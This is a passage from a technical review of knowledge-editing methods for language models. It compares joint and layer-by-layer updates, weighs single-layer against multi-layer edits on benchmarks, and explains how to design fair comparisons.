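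The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of order, because the parallel runs usually accepted more edits, about 28 against 19 for Qwen with the language model. The layer-by-layer runs also checked cumulative drift after each edit and could reject or shrink the next one. But KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, so about 50% more edits would only roughly double it, whereas it rose eightfold.

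Golnari and Sanei conclude that their method needs the layer-by-layer loop. This is not evidence against DOW-KE or LOKI, because they evaluate the combined updates throughout the optimisation.

### Memory, time and step size

People usually train a model block by block to save memory. *MISA* (2025) explains that frozen layers need no weight gradients, which also reduces the activations that training has to store. The saving is smaller for an edit. The figures below are calculated for five down-projections of Llama-3-8B and a batch of 100 facts. The memory figures include the gradients and Adam's two running averages, all in 32-bit precision.

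| Gradient steps on | Numbers updated at a time | Memory | Backpropagation per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full matrices, in turn | 59 million | 0.7 GB | 4 to 5 times the joint amount |
| Full matrices, together | 294 million | 3.5 GB | 1 |
| DOW-KE's A, together | 2 million | 0.02 GB | 1 |

Training all 8 billion weights would take about 96 GB on the same basis, so full fine-tuning may be possible only block by block. For an edit, working block by block saves less than 3 GB, compared with the 16 GB that the model itself takes in 16-bit precision.

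The saving also makes editing slower, because each layer's turn needs its own backward pass. According to the survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), block-wise methods often also need more epochs to match full training.

However, joint steps may have to be smaller. Suppose a unit change in any of five layers closes the gap by one unit, with the same penalty as in the two-number example. For one layer alone, the learning rate can again go up to 0.67. When all five move together, their effects add up, so the largest curvature is 11 and the limit falls to 0.18. The smaller steps could cancel most of the saving in backpropagation. The learning rate should therefore be retuned when switching from updates in turn to joint updates.

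Closed-form solves avoid gradient steps on the weights but need C, which takes 0.8 GB per layer for Llama-3-8B. AlphaEdit's projection matrix is just as large. In *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025), peak memory averaged over three small models was 17.2 GB for AlphaEdit and 10.1 GB for MEMIT.

Actual editing times are similar when facts arrive one at a time. Eskandar and colleagues measured 17.6 seconds per edit for LOKI and 20.2 for AlphaEdit on an H200 GPU. Judging by their timings, AlphaEdit also took roughly 2.3 hours to collect statistics for its five layers, but it only has to do this once per model. On a 32-billion-parameter model, *HoReN* (2026) reports 22.8 seconds per AlphaEdit edit. JEEP and MEMIT both took 3.6 hours to edit 10,000 facts on LLaMA-7B, so optimising two targets together added little time. Chen and colleagues give no running times for DOW-KE.

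### Sensitivity to order

Joint updates have no layer order, so they avoid the dependence on order that updates in turn can have, especially with a moving reference.

The order in which facts are trained matters with either approach. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of Llama-3-8B on 1,000 zsRE facts. Finishing each fact before starting the next gave 75.3% efficacy, while cycling through all the facts gave 99.7%.

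For least-squares edits to one matrix, Liu and colleagues derived a sequential update that removes this dependence. After each new fact, the weights are exactly those that a single batch solve for all the facts so far would produce. The update uses the original weights and a running sum over past keys. The result assumes that keys and target outputs stay fixed, which is harder to ensure across several layers.

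### Which approach to use

Joint gradient steps are the sensible choice for a modest batch and a few layers, if the update strongly protects other knowledge. They optimise the effect that matters and need no assumption about how changes travel between layers. DOW-KE's compact form suits batches of about 100 facts. With 10,000 facts in one batch, its matrices would hold 205 million numbers and lose most of their size advantage.

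Updating layers in turn with a closed-form solution is better suited to batches of thousands of facts, since one solve per layer handles them all. An editor that changes distant groups of layers should optimise their targets together, as JEEP does.

Updating layers in turn with gradient steps makes sense when there is too little memory to update them jointly, or when each layer's change must pass a check before the next layer is updated. Later layers cannot fully correct a poor early update, so such an edit should allow at least two passes. Adding together full updates that were computed separately is worth considering only if they are very small, and even then the editor should test the combined model before using it.

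## Do multi-layer edits beat single-layer edits?

Editing several layers takes more computation than editing one and can cause side effects in more places, so it is worthwhile only if it works better than editing a single well-chosen layer. The benefit depends on the task. One layer is usually enough for one fact, but there is more reason to edit several layers for large batches of facts or for questions that combine several facts. Few experiments vary only the number of layers, and in some comparisons another difference explains most of the result.

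### One fact at a time

*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* provides the best evidence on how much a single layer can achieve. It used R-ROME to edit facts from five datasets into GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-3-12B, trying each fact at every layer separately. It then compared the best fixed layer for each dataset with the best layer for each fact, chosen with hindsight.

On CounterFact, editing the fixed layer scored between 98.7% and 100% on the edited prompts, which leaves almost no room for improvement. It scored above 95% in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The main exception was WikiBio, where the edits are long biographical statements. Editing the fixed layer scored 82.6% on GPT-2 XL and 85.4% on Gemma, compared with 89.0% and 93.0% when the layer was chosen separately for each fact. All these scores are upper bounds, because the model is given the correct answer's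 earlier tokens during scoring.

You can find a good fixed layer without using the facts you plan to edit. A layer chosen on a different dataset scored only 1.8 points lower on average than one chosen on a sample of the same dataset. The paper also offers a faster way to choose a layer, which computes the gradient of the loss for the old answer and for the new one at each layer, then picks the layer where their inner product is largest. On GPT-2 XL, this was 30 to 60 times faster than trial edits at every layer.

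No single layer was best at everything. On zsRE with GPT-2 XL, layer 19 was best for the edited prompts, layer 17 for paraphrases, and layer 29 for questions that need a further reasoning step, though it scored only 48% on these.

In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) trained a six-layer model with 31 million parameters on invented facts about 120,000 subjects, so they knew exactly what it should remember. They then fine-tuned every possible subset of its layers. Fine-tuning only the MLP or only the attention module of a single layer was enough to change one fact. Fine-tuning additional layers tended to lower accuracy on the other facts.

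For a single short fact, then, one well-chosen layer is the sensible default.

### How resetting the weights reverses a result

One published comparison seems to strongly favour single-layer edits. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models*, Chung, Dong and colleagues (2026) edited 500 spoken CounterFact facts into Qwen2-Audio-7B, which combines an audio encoder with a language model. The scores below are harmonic means of efficacy, generalisation and specificity.

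| Edited part | One layer per part, weights reset | Several layers, edits accumulate | Several layers, weights reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio encoder | 71.4 | 63.5 | 78.8 |
| Language model | 64.1 | 51.1 | 71.4 |
| Both | 77.6 | 60.9 | 79.7 |

The first two columns give the original comparison, in which single-layer edits score 8 to 17 points higher than multi-layer edits. But Chung and colleagues restored the original weights after each single-layer edit and left the multi-layer edits in place, so by the end of the run the multi-layer editor was working on a model that already carried hundreds of other edits. The comparison was therefore between single editing and sequential editing.

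Resetting the weights in both cases raised the multi-layer scores by 15 to 20 points and reversed the result. Multi-layer edits led by about 7 points when they covered either part alone and by 2 points when they covered both. The experiment did not include accumulated single-layer edits, so it does not show whether single-layer or multi-layer edits hold up better over a sequence of edits.

Even the corrected lead is not due only to editing more layers. Both kinds of edit ran for ten steps, but the multi-layer edits used AlphaEdit's projection and a learning rate of 0.5, while the single-layer edits used no projection and a rate of 0.01. Single-layer efficacy was only 78% in the audio encoder and 80% in the language model. ROME usually achieves much higher efficacy with one layer, so the single-layer edits may not have reached their targets.

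The score of 77.6 is also not strictly a single-layer score, because that edit changes one layer of the audio encoder, runs the model again, and then changes one layer of the language model. This resembles one pass of block coordinate descent with two blocks. With the same update rule and resets, it scored 6 points higher than editing the audio layer alone and 13.5 points higher than editing the language-model layer alone. Compared with editing the audio layer alone, efficacy rose from 78.2% to 95.2% and specificity fell from 70.3% to 64.7%. These comparisons are cleaner evidence for adding a second layer than the comparison between the columns.

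### Large batches

The results in *Behemoth* reversed when Iofinova and Alistarh edited ten facts instead of one. Editing more layers was then generally associated with higher accuracy on the remaining facts, though test accuracy stopped improving after two layers. When they fine-tuned only MLPs, the first and last layers were the best choice. Two layers are a third of this small model, so the result does not show how many layers to edit in a 32-layer model.

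Editing more layers can partly make up for a small update at each one. When the update at each layer had rank 32, the edit generally needed several layers, but at rank 64 or more a single layer was enough. A full down-projection in a large model allows updates of much higher rank, so extra layers probably help MEMIT there by narrowing the gap that its preservation term leaves.

One layer can still hold a large batch of edits, as single-layer MEMIT showed on GPT-J and KLOD showed on Llama-3. However, single-layer MEMIT stored far fewer facts on Llama-2, and KLOD's edits often failed on paraphrases. For batches of thousands, editing several layers is safer with closed-form updates. One layer is worth trying first when the edits use gradient steps.

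### Long sequences

The clearest ablation in favour of extra layers comes from sequential editing. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, introduced MOSE, which multiplies the weight matrix by an orthogonal matrix Q instead of adding a change to it. MOSE chooses Q to minimise

λ‖QWK₀ − WK₀‖² + ‖QWK₁ − V₁‖²

where K₀ holds keys whose outputs should stay the same, K₁ holds the edited keys and V₁ their new values. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. However many edits follow one another, the overall size of the weight matrix therefore stays constant.

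MOSE selects a layer where the required change is small relative to the size of the weights and the strength of the layer's response. It then edits that layer and its two neighbours. In an ablation on Llama-3-8B, with CounterFact facts arriving in batches, editing only the selected layer worked better than editing a preset layer, and editing the selected layer with its neighbours worked best.

Xu and colleagues take the preset layer's poor result as a sign that knowledge is spread across layers. But that result comes from comparing two single layers, so it supports choosing the layer well. Only the last step, from one layer to three, tests the effect of editing more layers.

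MOSE may also need neighbouring layers more than other methods do. Its rotation cannot change the length of a layer's output, so one layer cannot reach a target value of a different length. The neighbouring layers can make up some of the difference.

In the paper's main comparison, the form of the update mattered more than the number of layers edited. After 4,000 successive edits to Llama-3-8B, ROME, which edits one layer, and MEMIT, which edits several, both scored zero on every measure. With 500 batches of ten facts, MOSE scored 94.2% on the edited prompts and preserved 88.2% of unrelated answers. AlphaEdit, which usually edits five layers of this model, scored 82.2% on the edited prompts and preserved 70.9% of unrelated answers.

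Results are similarly mixed for editors that add to the weights. BLUE, which edits two layers, did much better than MEMIT, which edits five, but DOW-KE, which updates its layers jointly, beat BLUE in five of six settings. Editing more layers can also cause new damage, as when MEMIT's combined updates impaired how the model weighs evidence.

Single-layer edits without strong protection can also deteriorate quickly. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* reports accuracy on the edited prompts at the layers it selected for zsRE. For GPT-2 XL, accuracy was 98.5% when edits were made separately and 82.7% after ten in a row. For Gemma, it was 95.4% and 48.9%, while Llama-2 showed no decline. These figures are rough because each sequence contained only ten facts.

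For long sequences of edits, an update rule that limits accumulated damage matters most. With such a rule, two or three layers are a reasonable starting point, and using more layers requires a separate test.

### Questions that combine two facts

A model often has to combine an edited fact with another fact. To say which country contains the world's tallest building, it must identify the Burj Khalifa and then recall where it is. If an edit changes the Burj Khalifa's location to Spain, the model should answer Spain.

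He, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* that editing a single layer cannot work for all multi-hop questions. Models tend to work out the intermediate answer in early layers and finish the reasoning in later ones. If an edit stores a building's new location in layer 5, the model may not identify the building until after that layer, when it can no longer use the edit.

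Their remedy, redundant editing, writes the same fact into several layers. They apply ROME to each layer of the original GPT-J separately, then load all the edited matrices into one model. The table shows accuracy on two-step questions, split by which step the edit changed, and two scores from 100 CounterFact facts.

| Edited layers | First step edited | Second step edited | Specificity | Fluency |
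|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 76.3% | 621 |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 65.6% | 543 |
| 5, 20 | 27.5% | 6.4% | 60.8% | 515 |
| 5, 10, 20 | 27.9% | 12.5% | 50.8% | 462 |
| 5, 10, 15, 20 | 25.4% | 16.2% | 38.8% | 388 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 17.0% | 290 |

Averaged over the two kinds of question, accuracy rose from 16.1% with edits to layer 5 alone to 31.6% with edits to six layers. All of the gain came from edits to the second step, while accuracy after edits to the first step fell by five points.

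He and colleagues report some loss of specificity and naturalness, which is an understatement. Specificity fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, and the generated text became highly repetitive. When the edit concerned the second step, accuracy on the unedited first step dropped from 74.9% to 50.1%. The model also became more likely to stop at the edited fact and give it as the final answer.

The single-layer results support the idea that depth matters. Deeper edits did worse when the fact was the first step and better when it was the second. But late edits generalise poorly, because the subject's key depends more on the prompt's wording in later layers. The cosine similarity between the keys from an original and a reworded prompt fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25.

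Depth does not fully explain the results. Editing layers 5 and 20 together scored 6.4% on second-step edits, below the 10.0% from editing layer 20 alone. The largest gains came with five or six layers, when the total change to the model was also largest. Each copy is meant to produce the new answer by itself, so six copies together probably overshoot.

Smaller copies might keep much of the benefit, but He et al. did not test them. Generalisation on CounterFact was still 99.5% with six layers, which suggests that the edit was stronger than necessary. The prompts in the study also favoured answers without written reasoning. The depth of the edit may matter less when a model writes down the first step, because it can then look up the second fact afresh.

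Multi-step knowledge is therefore a good reason to edit layers at different depths, but not to add several full-size copies of the same edit.

### Rules that take several forms

Rules raise a similar problem, because a model may use the same rule as a formula, as a verbal description or in a calculation. In *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) edited 200 rules from mathematics and physics. One edit changes the geometric mean of a and b from √(ab) to √(a + b), so the answer for 16 and 9 becomes 5.

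Causal tracing on four models linked formulas and descriptions to early layers and numerical examples to middle layers. In GPT-J, the effects peaked at layers 2 to 4 and 13 to 15. DMLE, an editing method that builds on MEMIT, makes one shared update to the early layers for formulas and descriptions and a separate update to the middle layers for numerical examples.

The ablation separates the effect of which layers are edited from the effect of how the method combines the three forms. "Application" is success at applying the new rule to numbers, and "consistency" is whether the model uses the new rule in all three forms.

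| Edit | Qwen2-7B, application | Qwen2-7B, consistency | Llama-3-8B, application | Llama-3-8B, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, one form at a time | 39.9% | 19.6% | 26.6% | 12.4% |
| Usual layers, a separate update for each form | 50.6% | 82.5% | 35.5% | 42.3% |
| Usual layers, one update for all forms | 51.4% | 84.3% | 37.3% | 43.0% |
| Matched layers, a separate update for each form | 63.9% | 84.9% | 40.4% | 44.3% |
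| DMLE | 64.6% | 87.6% | 41.2% | 45.9% |

Fitting one update to all three forms at the usual layers added less than two points to any score. Matching the layers to the forms raised application scores much more, by 13 points on Qwen2 and 5 on Llama-3. Most of the gain in consistency comes from including all three forms in the edit, since it appears even at the usual layers, whereas the MEMIT baseline edits each form independently.

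The ablation compares locations more than numbers of layers, because every version edits several layers. It also has no version with the locations swapped, which would show whether the match matters or whether any two separate depths would work as well. Among the baselines, ROME edits one layer and MEMIT edits several neighbouring ones. Adding neighbouring layers did little for rules: MEMIT's consistency was 2 to 5 points higher than ROME's on two models, equal on Qwen2 and 3 points lower on Llama-3.

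### Multi-layer edits can be harder to undo

Someone who receives an edited model may want to remove a harmful edit but not have the original weights. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made 100 edits and then tried to reverse 50 while keeping the rest. Their method splits the edited matrix into singular components and learns which entries of the strongest ones to shrink. For a multi-layer edit, it works from the highest edited layer down to the lowest.

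On CounterFact with Llama-3-8B, after some of the edits were reversed, the model gave the same next token as the original on 76% of the reversed facts with ROME, 59% with MEMIT and 50% with AlphaEdit. It also kept 84% of the other edits with ROME, compared with 55% with MEMIT and 57% with AlphaEdit. Jiang and colleagues suggest that spreading an edit over several layers makes its traces harder to isolate.

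The difference is not universal, since on zsRE the reversal method worked as well on MEMIT edits as on ROME edits for both GPT-2 XL (98% and 97%) and Mistral-7B (97% and 95%). The method tries to match a rough substitute for the original model, which it creates by deleting the strongest components. On Llama-3 with CounterFact, this substitute agreed with the original on 79% of the reversed facts after ROME but on only 61% after MEMIT. Most of the difference was therefore already present in the substitute.

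The person making the edit can save the original matrices beforehand and restore them to undo the edit exactly, however many layers it covers.

### What a fair comparison has to hold equal

Several differences can pass for an effect of the number of layers:

| Difference | How it can mislead | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of edits | One editor starts from the original model each time, the other from an already edited one | Reset the weights for both or for neither |
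| Total weight change | Several full-size copies change the model more than one edit does | Report the size of the change and test smaller copies |
| Tuning effort | Layers 5 to 20 offer 16 single layers but 8,008 sets of six, so the best set has more chances to win by luck | Allow equal numbers of trial runs and choose on separate facts |
| Layer choice | On zsRE with GPT-2 XL, random single layers averaged 59% on paraphrases, against 82% for a selected one | Compare with a well-chosen single layer |
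| Unequal drift | One edit may simply be stronger than the other | Compare success at equal drift |

A multi-layer edit can change the weights much less or much more than a single-layer edit, depending on how it divides the change among layers. Suppose that contributions from different layers add up, and that one layer alone needs a change of size 1 to produce the new answer. If six layers share the change equally, each makes a change of size 1/6, and the squares of these changes add up to 1/6. If each layer instead makes the full change, the squares add up to 6, which is 36 times as much. Edits of the same total size can still cause different amounts of drift, because some layers are more sensitive than others.

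A fairer experiment would apply the same editor to one, two and five layers of the same model. It would choose the layers and the scale of the updates using facts kept out of the final test, with the same number of trial runs for each layer count, and compare edit success at equal KL divergence on unrelated prompts. Repeating it with one fact, with 1,000 facts in one batch and with the same 1,000 in 20 batches would show how much the best number of layers depends on the number of facts and how they are batched.
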